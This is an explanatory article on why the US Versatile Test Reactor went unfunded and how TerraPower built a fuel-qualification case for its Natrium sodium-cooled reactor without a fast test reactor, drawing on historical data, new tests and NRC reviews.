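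This would need equipment for inserting and removing the rods, permission from the NRC, and a plant operator willing to take the risk, since a failed rod could interrupt electricity sales. The first cores also could not supply evidence for their own initial licences. Jensen and colleagues preferred a dedicated fast test reactor in the United States, but they thought that was many years away because the Versatile Test Reactor was still unfunded.

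## The Versatile Test Reactor and the decision not to fund it

The Versatile Test Reactor (VTR) was the Department of Energy's plan to give US developers a strong domestic source of fast neutrons. Congress called for such a reactor in a 2018 law and paid for early design work, but it has provided no money since fiscal 2021, which began on 1 October 2020. In July 2022 the department formally chose to build the VTR in Idaho, but it had no funds to do so and construction never began.

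### The design

The Department of Energy wanted mature technology, so it started from PRISM, a sodium-cooled power reactor that GE Hitachi had based on Experimental Breeder Reactor II. NRC staff had reviewed PRISM years earlier and found no obvious obstacle to licensing it. According to the department's record of decision, the VTR would have no equipment for generating electricity, and experiments would replace some of the fuel. The reactor would produce about 300 MW of heat, compared with 471 MW in the closest version of PRISM, and release that heat through ten large air-cooled heat exchangers. In an emergency, air rising through chimneys about 30 metres tall would carry heat away from the reactor vessel without pumps.

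The core would hold 66 fuel assemblies, each with 217 pins, inside rings of reflectors and shielding. The target was a flux of at least 4 × 10¹⁵ fast neutrons per square centimetre per second, about the same as the peak at Joyo in Japan and less than half the 10¹⁶ that several developers had requested. Samples up to a metre long were to receive at least 30 displacements per atom (dpa) a year. At that rate a new steel would reach 100 dpa in a little over three years, compared with 18 to 40 years in the Advanced Test Reactor (ATR), depending on the ATR's power.

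Experimenters could put simple samples almost anywhere in the core or the reflector, in place of an ordinary assembly. Experiments with instruments needed an opening in the reactor's cover for cables, and the design had only six such positions. One of them could take a "rabbit", a device that moves small samples in and out while the reactor runs. Six is few compared with the 15 to 35 test rigs in Halden's core, so companies wanting live measurements would probably have had to queue.

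The VTR was "versatile" partly because developers could have tested materials in coolants other than sodium. The engineers planned to put the samples in cartridges, which are long, sealed tubes that each replace one assembly and contain a closed loop of another coolant, such as molten lead, molten salt or helium. A small pump or blower circulates this coolant past the samples, and heat passes through the tube's wall into the reactor's sodium flowing around it. The two coolants never mix, and experimenters can remove the whole cartridge after the test.

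The cartridge wall also helps set the temperature. Lead freezes at 327 °C and some fluoride salts at about 460 °C, so a salt loop may have to run hotter than the sodium around it. A gas-filled gap between two layers of the wall can insulate the loop. Neither sodium nor thin steel slows neutrons much, so the samples still receive mostly fast neutrons.

The choice of site depended largely on the facilities for handling samples after a test. Some irradiated samples react with air, so technicians first take them apart by remote control in a shielded room filled with argon. Idaho National Laboratory already had such a room beside the proposed site, while Oak Ridge, the other candidate, would have needed a new four-level building.

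### Approvals and appropriations

Congress pays for large projects in two steps. An authorisation law sets out what a department should do and how much it may receive, and an appropriation then provides the money, usually a year at a time. The department also has its own approval process, with five "critical decisions" that run from approving the need for a project to completing it, according to *Action Needed to Approve Advanced Test Reactor Spent Fuel Plan* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. The VTR received the first two approvals.

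| Date | Decision | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2018 and 2019 | Congress funds early planning and design | $35 million, then $65 million |
| September 2018 | Congress directs the department to finish a fast test reactor by the end of 2025, as far as practicable | – |
| February 2019 | The department approves the mission need | Estimate of $3–6 billion |
| September 2020 | The department approves the concept and a new cost range | $2.6–5.8 billion |
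| December 2020 | The Energy Act of 2020 moves the deadline to 2026 and authorises funding | More than $2 billion |
| December 2020 | Congress appropriates money for fiscal 2021 | $45 million |
| March 2022 | Congress appropriates money for fiscal 2022 | Nothing, against $145 million requested |
| July 2022 | The department decides to build in Idaho | – |
| December 2022 | Congress appropriates money for fiscal 2023 | Nothing, against $45 million requested |

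Congress authorised more than $2 billion for the VTR and appropriated $45 million in the same act. The department had asked for a large increase for fiscal 2021, but the House bill included $65 million and the Senate bill $25 million (S&P Global, 2021). The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development*, which covers the 2022 budget, reports that Congress also told the department to draw up a plan for building the VTR as a public-private partnership, possibly with payments tied to milestones.

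The department then asked for $145 million for fiscal 2022, more than three times as much as the year before, to begin preliminary design. In July 2021 House appropriators left the VTR out of their bill, and Senate appropriators did the same. In September the House science committee put $95 million for the VTR into President Biden's $3.5 trillion spending package, which did not have to go through the appropriations committees. That package stalled, and the final appropriations act in March 2022 contained nothing for the VTR.

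By then the project could not realistically meet its legal deadline. Physics Today's *Idaho project tests the limits of DOE aid to advanced reactors* (2021) reported that the department planned to decide in 2027 whether to start construction, which could take up to five years. Even if Congress had funded everything on time, the reactor would have been finished around 2032, six years late.

The request for fiscal 2023 fell back to $45 million. The Energy Communities Alliance, which represents communities near the department's sites, contrasted this with a likely cost of at least $3 billion. At $45 million a year, it would take 58 years to cover even the lowest official cost estimate. The department could have used that money to keep a design team together and asked for more later, but it could not have started building the reactor.

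### The case against a new reactor

The best-known critic of the VTR was Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the US advocacy group the Union of Concerned Scientists. He had argued in 2019 that existing US reactors could supply fast neutrons more cheaply. Seth Grae, chief executive of the fuel developer Lightbridge, also wanted to make more use of the ATR. He told Physics Today that about $30 million could triple its test capacity, but that companies with large reactor projects were "looking for billions, not tens of millions".

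Supporters replied that the ATR's flux was about a tenth of what the VTR's would be. Extra test positions would shorten the queue but would not make each test faster. Jeff Terry, a physicist at the Illinois Institute of Technology, estimated that the VTR could do ten years of the ATR's irradiation work in three. Grae's proposal suited Lightbridge, whose fuel is for light-water reactors, but offered little to a company that needed to know how its cladding would behave after 100 dpa of damage from fast neutrons. Lyman's case was stronger for studies of the fuel itself, because the ATR's cadmium-lined baskets already give useful results for those.

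#### Could Natrium do both jobs?

Lyman's more difficult challenge concerned Natrium, TerraPower's sodium-cooled plant. In 2020 the department had promised Natrium $2 billion over seven years, and had also chosen TerraPower and GE Hitachi to design and build the VTR. The two reactors would share many features, including their pumps, heat exchangers and sodium-cleaning equipment. Natrium was due in 2028, several years before the VTR. Lyman thought that taxpayers should not pay for two nearly identical reactors, and that adapting Natrium to take experiments would save billions and let researchers start sooner. In 2016 GE Hitachi had itself proposed a reactor that would both run tests and generate electricity.

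Kemal Pasamehmetoglu, who ran the VTR project at Idaho National Laboratory, replied that a combined reactor would do both jobs badly. He pointed out that Russia, the main US rival in fast reactors, was building a separate test reactor. The fuel plans for the two US projects support his argument. The VTR might have replaced up to 45 of its 66 fuel assemblies in a typical year, while Natrium's owners eventually wanted fuel that could stay in the core for a long time. A power plant also loses income whenever it stops to load or remove an experiment.

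But Lyman's idea could have been useful without matching the VTR. Even a few test positions in Natrium would have given US developers access to fast neutrons, which they lacked, and by 2025 Idaho's own planners were suggesting this. Experiments with live instruments would be harder to add later because their cables need openings through the top of the reactor.

#### Who should pay?

Senators on the appropriations committee were concerned that the department had no commitments of money or other help from companies or foreign governments. In 2019 the department had invited companies to become partners and received four responses. Pasamehmetoglu said three of them did not match what the project needed, which was a company able to design and build the reactor. In June 2021 the department, the laboratory and the Natrium partners signed an agreement to share technology. They called it a public-private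 partnership, but it specifically excluded cost sharing.

Pasamehmetoglu doubted that companies would pay for a reactor their competitors could use, and asked whether a company that did pay could exclude the others. He argued that the government had always paid for Idaho's test reactors and should pay for the VTR too. Researchers who published their results would use it for free, while companies that wanted to keep their results secret would pay.

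He seems to have been too pessimistic, since several partners bought shares of the Jules Horowitz Reactor's testing capacity in advance. A similar arrangement could have shown Congress that the VTR had customers, although, as in France, it might not have protected the government from cost overruns.

#### How many developers needed it?

Supporters presented the VTR as useful to almost the whole industry. Developers of reactors cooled by sodium, lead or molten salt could have tested fuels, materials and sensors there, and the department expected it to help existing plants too. Carl Perez, head of Elysium Industries, supported it even though his company planned to finish its own prototype molten-salt reactor by 2028. He thought Elysium would benefit from the experience the laboratory's staff gained in building a reactor.

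Perez supported the VTR but did not commit to buying testing time, and other companies had less use for it. X-energy, which had won the department's other $2 billion award, was developing a gas-cooled reactor that runs on slow neutrons. Natrium would start with fuel technology from Experimental Breeder Reactor II. In 2016, several developers, including TerraPower, had told the department's advisers that they could reach the market without a new test reactor.

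Jennifer Gordon of the Atlantic Council answered that a first plant was not enough. In Reuters Events' *US budget omission leaves VTR proponents rushing to defend tech*, she compared a developer that stopped improving its fuel to Betamax, the video format that lost to its rivals. Kathryn Huff, then acting head of the department's nuclear office, likewise argued that the country needed demonstration reactors for the sprint and a test reactor for the marathon. This is the best argument for the VTR, because better cladding and longer-lasting fuel could lower the cost of every later plant. But it is hard to turn into firm orders, because a company with no operating reactor has little reason to sign a contract in 2021 for tests of its second or third fuel in the 2030s.

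Thomas Graham and Richard Mies, who co-chaired an Atlantic Council coalition on nuclear energy, made a strategic argument for the VTR that did not depend on how many companies signed up. They warned that Russia could commercialise new reactors faster if it had the only suitable test reactor. Graham was also chairman of Lightbridge, whose chief executive complained that cheaper improvements to the ATR were being neglected. The two positions are compatible, but Congress had to decide which project to fund first.

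#### Plutonium

The VTR's first core would have used an alloy of 70 per cent uranium, 20 per cent plutonium and 10 per cent zirconium. Pasamehmetoglu said plutonium would increase the neutron flux and keep the reactor small. The reactor would have needed 400 to 540 kilograms of plutonium a year in finished fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 8 kilograms as the approximate amount from which someone could make a bomb, so a year's supply would have been enough for at least 50 bombs. The department estimated that 60 years of operation could require up to 34 tonnes of plutonium, including losses in manufacturing.

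The Union of Concerned Scientists has long opposed plutonium fuel because separated plutonium is easier to steal and use in a weapon than plutonium inside highly radioactive spent fuel. Making fuel for the VTR would have required purifying plutonium, casting it and perhaps moving it between Idaho and South Carolina. The department planned to do the work in sealed gloveboxes and to extend the high-security fence at its Idaho site around most of the reactor complex. It also promised not to recover plutonium from the spent fuel, which it would dilute before disposal.

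Some people saw the plutonium as a reason to build the reactor. The United States has a large surplus from its weapons programme, part of which the department has to remove from South Carolina. *House Spending Bill Would Slash Versatile Test Reactor* (Leone, 2021) described the VTR as one possible way to dispose of the surplus. Irradiating the plutonium would make it much harder to steal. But the department also named Europe as a possible source if US plutonium was unavailable, and using imported plutonium would not have reduced the American surplus.

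The spent fuel raised a more local problem. Under an agreement with Idaho, the federal government has to remove all its spent nuclear fuel from the state by 2035 or pay $60,000 a day, if Congress provides the money. A reactor that opened in 2032 would have produced nearly all its spent fuel after the 2035 deadline, and the country has no permanent repository. The department was still discussing the problem with Idaho when it approved the VTR.

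### Why Congress refused

Congress never published a clear reason for giving the VTR nothing in fiscal 2022. Staff of the two appropriations committees did not answer Physics Today's questions. The omission was probably deliberate, although Reuters Events left open the possibility of an oversight. Both chambers omitted the project in the summer of 2021, supporters protested, and the final act omitted it again the following March.

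The clearest documented objection is the lack of partners. Senators raised it in their report on the 2021 budget and asked for a partnership plan by late January 2021. In October the department said it was still working on the plan. Congress had asked for the plan when it refused a large increase, so the delay probably made an even larger request the next year harder to justify. No known committee report gives this as the reason for the zero funding.

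*Senate Report 117-36*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's report on the 2022 budget, does not mention the VTR in its discussion of nuclear energy. The committee recommended the full $370 million for the Advanced Reactor Demonstration Program, which supported Natrium and other new designs, and said the money should go towards "actual construction of real demonstration reactors". The senators thought the United States could regain its lead in nuclear energy only by starting to deploy advanced reactors. They also ended a smaller programme for reactor concepts, explaining that the demonstrations had made it duplicative, but they gave no such explanation for the VTR.

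The budget was tight as well. The committee recommended $1,591 million for the nuclear office, $83 million more than in 2021 but $260 million less than the administration wanted. The VTR request alone had risen by $100 million, more than the office's entire increase. Leaving out the VTR accounted for more than half of the $260 million cut from the administration's request. In *A Statement from Craig Piercy*, Piercy (2021) said on behalf of the American Nuclear Society that it was disappointed but accepted that House appropriators faced difficult funding choices. Richard Meserve, a former NRC chairman who co-chaired the department's nuclear advisory committee, also questioned whether the budget could support both the VTR and the demonstrations.

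Competition with the demonstrations is therefore a plausible explanation, but the final 2022 budget fits it less well. In November 2021 a separate infrastructure law provided $2.5 billion for the demonstration programme over four years. This allowed Congress to give the two largest projects $184 million less in the ordinary budget than the administration had requested, a difference larger than the VTR's entire request. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress added $65 million for other possible demonstrations and $39 million for a supply of uranium enriched to a higher level, but still gave the VTR nothing. Congress could probably have found another $45 million to keep the design team working if enough members had wanted to.

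Later costs may have worried appropriators more. Spread over the ten years to 2032, a cost of $2.6–5.8 billion averages $260–580 million a year, or 17–38 per cent of the nuclear office's 2021 budget. Costs would have exceeded that average in some years of construction. Appropriators who expected to refuse those sums had little reason to spend $145 million on a more detailed design. No committee member has confirmed this reasoning, but it fits the decision to stop the project rather than slow it down.

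A demonstration reactor also has practical advantages when competing for public money. Natrium had a company behind it, a planned completion date and a requirement that private investors pay at least half the cost. The project would end with a working power plant. The VTR's benefits would have come later, been harder to see and been spread among companies that had promised nothing. Better fuel might have saved money at dozens of future plants, but in 2021 nobody could say which plants or how much.

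Supporters disagreed about whether Congress was a reliable sponsor. In September 2021 the American Nuclear Society thanked House appropriators for "a consistent and growing level of federal stewardship" of nuclear science. In 2023 the Atlantic Council described funding for nuclear research facilities as "sporadic and fickle". The society had reason to be polite, because it was writing to the people who controlled the budget. Both descriptions can still be accurate, because a research budget can grow steadily while Congress starts and abandons large facilities.

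### The VTR's status since 2022

In July 2022 a critic of the project wrote to the Department of Energy that the VTR had been terminated and asked it not to issue a decision. The department replied that the project had not been terminated, because Congress had withheld money for only one year and the Energy Act still authorised the reactor. It said it could finish the environmental review while it sought funds. In its record of decision, the department chose Idaho as the site for the reactor but did not decide where to make the fuel or commit any money to construction. Its announcement, *DOE Selects Sodium-Cooled Fast Reactor Design for Versatile Test Reactor in Idaho* (2022), made clear that the project still depended on an appropriation.

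The department's 2022 decision did not cancel the VTR, which formally remains an authorised project with a chosen site. In practice, it has no funding and has stopped. The funding table in the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Energy FY 2027 Congressional Justification* has no line for the VTR in 2025, 2026 or the 2027 request. The Energy Act authorised money only through 2026. Congress could still appropriate funds after that, but supporters would have to persuade the same committees without a current authorised sum to cite.

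Jackie Toth of the Good Energy Collective, a group that supports nuclear power, warned in 2021 that shelving the VTR was the most dangerous option. She argued that the engineers would find other work and Congress would lose interest, so the project could not simply resume where it had stopped. The plutonium may also go to other users, because the current administration wants to make surplus plutonium available to companies that make fuel for advanced reactors.

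The fast-neutron project now under way in Idaho is much smaller. The Molten Chloride Reactor Experiment is a partnership between the government, the utility Southern Company, TerraPower and CORE POWER, which wants to use reactors at sea. The experiment should run for 12 months and could start in 2028, according to the National Reactor Innovation Center (NRIC, 2026). It would be the first fast reactor of its kind to operate with molten salt. It could show how such a core behaves, but it is not a general test reactor where other developers can expose their materials to high doses of radiation.

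The department has since made a similar choice about slow-neutron testing. It had been studying ways to provide this testing until the 2080s by maintaining, upgrading or replacing the ATR, with options costing $4.9–19.8 billion. In December 2025 officials told GAO that they had suspended the project and would instead try to keep the present reactor running until at least the early 2050s, for about $1.26 billion over 20 years. The ATR ran for an average of only 121 days a year between 2015 and early 2025, while the Navy wanted 200. Its spent fuel is also filling the available storage, and the reactor may have to stop after 2030 unless the department makes more room.

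## How Natrium's developer made its case without a fast test reactor

TerraPower's first Natrium plant, a sodium-cooled fast reactor near Kemmerer, Wyoming, should produce 840 MW of heat. Its fuel has to withstand fast neutrons for years, but TerraPower could not run that fuel through a full life in a test reactor before applying to build the plant. In January 2023 the company sent the NRC a 119-page report on how it would qualify the fuel anyway.

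TerraPower (2023) had "no operating fast-spectrum reactor available to perform final tests", so it proposed to remove fuel from the plant as it ran and check that the fuel was behaving as expected. It would base its case for starting the plant on results from closed reactors, new examinations of old fuel, laboratory tests and computer models. Much of this work was unfinished. TerraPower wanted the NRC to agree in advance that the evidence would be sufficient once complete, which would reduce the risk of spending years on the wrong tests.

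### What limits the life of a fuel pin

Natrium will start with fuel that TerraPower calls Type 1. Each pin is a rod of uranium with 10 per cent zirconium by weight, inside a tube of HT9, the steel that hardly swelled in FFTF. The rod fills 75 per cent of the cross-sectional area inside the tube, so its diameter has to grow by about 15 per cent before it touches the steel. Sodium in the gap carries heat from the rod to the tube.

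On 5 June 2024, James Vollmer of TerraPower described the fuel's behaviour to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), independent experts who advise the NRC. According to the transcript, the NRC's *ACRS 716th Meeting* (2024), the fuel reaches the tube at a burnup of roughly 2 per cent, during its first cycle in the reactor. By then its pores have joined up, so fission gas can escape into an empty space at the top of the pin. The fuel is also soft, almost like putty, so it does not strain the tube the way a hard ceramic pellet would.

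Once the fuel touches the steel tube, the two can react, which weakens the inside of the tube. If a pin runs to 10 per cent burnup, about four-fifths of it comes after contact. Vollmer thought this reaction was the process most likely to limit the fuel's life. The stress in the tube is roughly the gas pressure times the tube's radius, divided by the thickness of sound steel. If the reaction ruins a tenth of the wall, the stress on the rest rises by 11 per cent, and hot steel stretches faster under higher stress.

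TerraPower derived its acceptance criteria from the NRC's rules. Normal operation and expected disturbances must not damage the fuel. In an accident, the analysis must not underestimate how many fuel pins fail, coolant must still be able to remove the heat, and damage must never prevent the control rods from going in. For each limit, TerraPower's engineers listed the physical processes that could bring the fuel closer to it and ranked each process by its importance and how well they understood it. They used this ranking to decide which tests to run.

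### Data from EBR-II and FFTF

Most of the evidence comes from EBR-II and FFTF, the two US fast reactors that closed in the 1990s. The records cover whole fuel pins that ran to high burnup, the properties of the fuel and steel, and accident tests. EBR-II's pins were much shorter than Natrium's. FFTF had longer pins, and in its later years it ran a series of metal-fuel assemblies to prepare for a switch from mixed oxide fuel.

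TerraPower designed Type 1 to stay close to this record. Its fuel column is almost exactly as tall as FFTF's, because the company did not want to extrapolate beyond tested heights. The pin is slightly wider than FFTF's but within the range of other metal-fuel experiments. NRC staff thought the remaining differences were small or helpful. For example, Natrium's pins have a much larger space for fission gas, which keeps the pressure down.

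The old measurements also have to meet current quality requirements, which cover matters such as instrument calibration and record-keeping. To qualify old data, engineers can show that the original controls were equivalent to today's, compare the data with independent results, repeat some of the measurements or ask outside experts to review the data. TerraPower has worked for years with the Department of Energy's laboratories to obtain and qualify the data it needs.

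Such checks work well for a property like strength, which engineers can measure again, but less well for the conditions inside a reactor 35 years ago. If a pin's temperature was poorly recorded, engineers have to reconstruct it with a model of the reactor.

Even accurate data may not match Natrium's conditions. The government's test fuel was highly enriched and ran at high power, so it reached its final burnup quickly. Natrium's uranium will be less than 20 per cent enriched and its pins will take longer, so the chemical attack will have more time. If diffusion controls the attack, its depth grows roughly with the square root of time. A Natrium pin that took twice as long as an old pin to reach the same burnup, with the steel at the same temperature, would then lose about 1.4 times as much of its wall. If the old pin lost 10 per cent, the Natrium pin would lose 14 per cent, and the stress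 on its remaining steel would be 16 per cent higher than in an undamaged tube.

### New examinations of old pins

FFTF's metal-fuel pins resemble Natrium's more closely than any others, but nobody examined most of them after they left the reactor. TerraPower has now paid laboratories to examine them, mostly to measure the chemical attack. Because the pins have already been exposed to fast neutrons, the company can get new fast-reactor results without a fast reactor.

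The examinations should show whether FFTF's long pins behaved like EBR-II's short ones, which have fuller records. They show only each pin's final state, and they cannot show what a pin would have done after another two years or at a higher temperature than any pin in the collection reached.

TerraPower also plans to put full-length FFTF pins through severe accident tests in TREAT, the Idaho reactor that delivers short bursts of power. TREAT cannot build up years of radiation damage, but these pins already have it. Furnace tests will add data on how irradiated pins behave when they overheat. The results should help establish how much margin remains before a pin fails. The national laboratories' review of metal fuel by Di Lemma, Capriotti and colleagues had found that more data on this would be useful. But the supply of old pins is limited, and no US reactor can replace those destroyed in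 testing.

### Testing the steel

Old HT9 results apply to Natrium only if manufacturers can still make equivalent steel. TerraPower began working on this in about 2011. It obtained three batches from several suppliers, with compositions that covered the range its specification allowed, and compared them with HT9 left over from the government's programme.

Part of this comparison took place in BOR-60, the Russian fast reactor, where new and old samples were irradiated side by side to about 85 dpa. That dose would take 14 years in HFIR, the test reactor at Oak Ridge, which provides roughly 6 dpa a year. TerraPower had thus used a fast reactor to test its steel, though it had none for final tests of its fuel. In June 2024 the samples had still not returned to the United States, and Vollmer said workers were packing them.

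In other tests, TerraPower has kept HT9 steel hot for up to 50,000 hours (5.7 years) to see whether time at high temperature alone changes the steel's structure. Tests of how slowly it stretches under load have run for up to 70,000 hours (8 years). Both address the main weakness of the old record, too little time at temperature, but the samples are not irradiated during the tests, so a model has to combine these effects with those of radiation.

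TerraPower can use HFIR to answer some of the remaining questions. It plans to weld its pins by a different method from the one used in the past, so it needs to know how radiation affects the new welds. Most of the welds lie outside the part of the core where radiation is strongest, and Vollmer expected them to receive less than 5 dpa, which HFIR can deliver in under a year. Welds in the control assemblies will receive more, and TerraPower must make sure its tests cover them.

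The company can also test complete assemblies without neutrons. At its laboratory in Bellevue, Washington, engineers bend full-length assemblies, put them in a pit and measure how much force it takes to pull them out. In a fast reactor, heat and radiation bend the assemblies, and a small movement of fuel can change the power of the whole core. The laboratory can reproduce the bending forces and the heat but not years of uneven swelling, so TerraPower has compared its calculations with records from older fast reactors. Many of those reactors used oxide fuel, but Vollmer argued that the temperature differences and radiation effects in the surrounding steel were largely the same.

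### Simulated fuel

TerraPower also tried to study the chemical attack outside a reactor. It imitated high-burnup fuel by making fresh metal fuel that contained some of the elements fission produces, then tested how this fuel reacted with cladding. If the method had worked, the company could have studied many temperatures and burnups cheaply, without waiting for a reactor or handling highly radioactive material.

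The simulated fuel attacked the steel more aggressively than real fuel had in reactors. In older models, radiation itself had made no difference to the attack, so TerraPower suspected that its mixture of elements did not match that of used fuel closely enough. David Petti, a member of the committee, recalled that researchers on light-water fuel had once tried something similar and had taken two years to discover that their simulated fuel gave far too pessimistic results.

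Pessimistic tests lead to cautious limits, which would have forced TerraPower to remove fuel earlier than necessary. A mixture that is too harsh at one temperature is also not necessarily too harsh at another. The company now bases its formula for the attack strictly on reactor data and uses the simulated fuel only to understand the mechanism, which might help it improve the model later.

TerraPower therefore depends on old fuel pins for data on the process it considers most limiting. Laboratory tests could not replace those pins, and the company knew this only because it had reactor results for comparison. Without such results, a developer with an entirely new fuel might have mistaken the simulated rate of attack for the real one.

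### Computer models

TerraPower calculates the behaviour of its fuel in two stages. A fast program called CRUCIBLE runs inside the core-design software and estimates gas release, fuel growth, temperature and strain, so engineers can see whether a proposed core is likely to meet the fuel limits. Once they have a promising design, a more detailed program called ALCHEMY uses the power history of individual pins to calculate the strain in many small elements of each pin's tube. A third program, OXBOW, predicts how the assemblies bend and press on each other.

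These programs let TerraPower apply the results from FFTF to a pin with a slightly different diameter, power and lifetime. The engineers also check the programs by using them to predict the outcome of an experiment before running it.

The programs cannot make up for missing measurements. TerraPower's formula for chemical attack comes from reactor data, so ALCHEMY has a sound basis for predictions within the range of those data but a much weaker one outside it. NRC staff told the committee that the models appeared to cover the necessary geometry and physics. The staff had not reviewed them in detail because TerraPower was still collecting the data to check them against.

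### Monitoring the first cores

Natrium's surveillance programme will use lead demonstration assemblies, from which technicians can easily remove individual pins. After each cycle of the first fuel's life, operators will replace one of these assemblies with a fresh one. They will inspect and measure some of the pins from the used assembly, send them to a laboratory for detailed examination, and compare the results with the old data and the models. Operators will also monitor the core for leaking pins while the plant runs.

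TerraPower will not return the assemblies to the core after examining them, so it has to follow the fuel through its life by comparing different pins removed at different ages, whereas Halden's staff could measure a rod and then continue the same test. The removable pins will also differ slightly from ordinary pins, which each have a wire wound around them to keep them apart from their neighbours. Only the neighbours' wires will keep a removable pin apart from them. Vollmer expected the effect to be very small, and TerraPower is testing the coolant flow to check.

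Some pins, the lead pins, will contain more highly enriched uranium so that they reach a given burnup before the rest of the core. Suppose ordinary pins gain 2.5 per cent burnup per cycle and reach 10 per cent after four cycles, while the lead pins gain 3.3 per cent per cycle and reach 10 per cent after three. The company then has one cycle to cool, transport and examine the lead pins before the ordinary pins reach the same burnup.

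This head start makes the lead pins less representative. In the example, they reach 10 per cent burnup in three-quarters of the time that ordinary pins take, so the chemical attack has less time to develop. Their steel has also received about three-quarters of the damage, because extra enrichment makes the fuel split faster without adding much to the surrounding neutron flux. The lead pins would give good warning of problems that depend on burnup but might not reveal some that depend on time or dose. TerraPower intends to run other pins under the most demanding conditions in the core, which may partly compensate for this.

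The number of pins matters too. Finding no leaks in 30 pins would, on its own, rule out only a leak rate above about 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Measuring the depth of attack on the pin walls is much more informative. If the deepest attack in 30 pins has consumed a small part of the wall and is deepening as predicted, the pins are unlikely to fail soon afterwards.

Surveillance is useful for damage that develops slowly enough to act on. If the attack goes deeper than expected, the operator can shorten the fuel's life or reduce the power. Normal operation gives no comparable warning about sudden accidents, because the pins do not experience them, so TerraPower needs the TREAT and furnace tests for those. The ACRS's *Summary Report* (2024) likewise describes surveillance as a way to manage any uncertainty that remains after the testing and the checks on the models are complete.

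### The NRC's evaluation

TerraPower had asked for a review lasting about a year. The NRC accepted the report for review in March 2023 and issued a draft evaluation on 20 March 2024. The staff agreed that the historical data generally applied to Type 1 fuel and that TerraPower's planned tests were suitable for filling the gaps. Some of Natrium's operating conditions were at the edge of the range of the old data or perhaps slightly beyond it, but the staff expected the differences to have little effect.

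| Part of the case | What the NRC staff accepted | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | TerraPower's specifications and design documents | More detail on any material other than uranium-zirconium and HT9 |
| Fuel limits | The choice of processes to limit | The numerical limits |
| Computer models | Their general scope | A detailed review and comparison with data |
| Historical data | Its relevance to Type 1 | Results from the new tests and from surveillance |
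| Radioactive releases | A separate report on the subject | How much material the fuel must retain in an accident |

The staff said they would need the missing limits before they could consider the fuel fully qualified. TerraPower had agreed, for instance, that it must limit the strain in the cladding, but the staff had not yet seen the figure. As a condition of the draft evaluation, TerraPower also had to specify the retention and release of radioactive material.

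On 27 June 2024 the advisory committee concluded that comparing Natrium's proposed operating range with the historical record gave confidence that the fuel would have adequate margin in normal operation and during power surges. But it also wrote that "significant work remains" to qualify the fuel, the control assemblies and the system that holds the core together.

That last system worried the committee more than the pins did. Pads on the assemblies press against each other and control how the core bends as it heats up. NRC staff said that a similar approach had been tried at FFTF, but the committee regarded Natrium's version as unique. TerraPower had promised to monitor the system during operation to check the predicted effects of radiation. The committee recommended that the NRC review and approve a detailed monitoring plan before the plant starts.

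The committee nevertheless supported issuing the evaluation with its conditions, and the NRC issued the final version on 22 October 2024 as *TerraPower Final SE Fuel and Control Assembly Qualification* (2024). This approved TerraPower's method of qualifying the fuel, but the fuel itself was not yet qualified.

### The construction permit

In the United States, a company can build a reactor under a construction permit and apply for an operating licence later. TerraPower applied for Natrium's construction permit in March 2024 through a subsidiary, US SFR Owner. On 4 March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) authorised its staff to issue the permit. It was the first in more than 50 years under these rules for a commercial reactor not cooled by ordinary water, according to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order*.

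The permit does not approve Natrium's design. An applicant can ask the NRC to approve the safety of particular features at this stage, but the NRC's *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2025) explains that US SFR Owner did not, so the staff made no such findings. The commissioners had to find reasonable assurance that the company would resolve the open safety questions by the time it finished construction. The company expects to finish by 28 February 2031. It can therefore build the plant while it completes its fuel tests, but it takes the financial risk that the results will be worse than expected.

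On this timetable, TerraPower can use three substitutes for a test reactor before it applies to operate the plant: examining FFTF pins, running accident tests and checking its models. Surveillance results can only come afterwards, so the operating licence will have to rest on the earlier work, with enough margin to cover whatever surveillance might later reveal.

The commissioners' order named possible reactions between sodium and molten salt in the plant's heat exchangers as one of the greatest uncertainties, and required annual reports on research into them. It also discussed fires from leaking sodium, but did not single out fuel performance as a major uncertainty. That is encouraging for TerraPower, but it is limited evidence, because the commissioners considered whether their staff's review was sufficient and did not repeat the technical work. The staff had reviewed 13 TerraPower reports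 alongside the application, including some on parts of the plant other than the fuel. They found that the company had either met the conditions attached to the reports or could reasonably leave those conditions to the operating licence.

Accidents remain the least settled part of the fuel case. Uranium and the iron in the steel cladding can form a mixture that melts at about 700 °C, far below the steel's melting point. In June 2025 the advisory committee warned the NRC that such melting in a rare accident would make the course of the accident and the release of radioactive material much more uncertain. It wanted TerraPower to address this in its application for an operating licence. In November the committee supported the construction permit, but in its letter to the NRC it listed the evaluation of uncertainties and the size of the safety margins among the subjects that would need special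 attention later.

The regulator is also still building its own knowledge. For example, it commissioned Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to study how metal fuel can be damaged or fail, and the laboratory published *Degradation and Failure Phenomena of Advanced Reactor Fuel Concepts* in April 2026.

### Type 1B and the cost of caution

TerraPower plans to eventually replace Type 1 fuel with Type 1B, which should reach a much higher burnup, getting more energy from the uranium and reducing refuelling. The company has kept the main design changes confidential, but they depart further from the EBR-II and FFTF designs, so the old data will be less useful.

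TerraPower's work on the two fuels has advanced at different speeds. In early 2021, its *Advanced SFR Type 1 Fuel Pin Qualification Plan* promised a separate plan for Type 1B. Two years later, the company's list of its earlier submissions to the NRC included plans for the Type 1 pin and the fuel assembly, but not for the Type 1B pin. The national laboratories have similar priorities. Jensen and colleagues put qualifying established metal-fuel designs ahead of work on the next generation.

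The lack of a fast test reactor had its clearest effect on Type 1 fuel. Vollmer told the committee that TerraPower believed the fuel could safely stay in the core for an additional cycle, but the company limited the fuel's life to what the historical record covered because it lacked the evidence to claim more. If fuel normally stays for four cycles, the operator replaces a quarter of the core at each refuelling. With five cycles, it would replace a fifth and so buy 20 per cent less fuel. The actual saving depends on Natrium's schedule.

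So far, the lack of a fast test reactor has done more to limit what TerraPower could attempt than to obstruct approval. This is consistent with what several developers, including TerraPower, told the Department of Energy's advisers in 2016. It also fits the view of an expert panel, described by Ott, Garner and Denman, that rated knowledge of fast-reactor fuel as highly mature under conservative operating conditions, since a developer that accepts those conditions can use evidence that others have already paid for.

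The argument has limits. TerraPower has only a construction permit so far, and the NRC could still find its fuel evidence inadequate when it applies to operate the plant. The company might have chosen a familiar fuel even if a test reactor had been available, since it had a government-backed demonstration to finish and other new equipment to deal with. Its success also depends on earlier work at two fast test reactors that the United States no longer has. For a company whose fuel or coolant has no comparable history, the lack of test capacity could block a licence or force it to build a small reactor of its own first.

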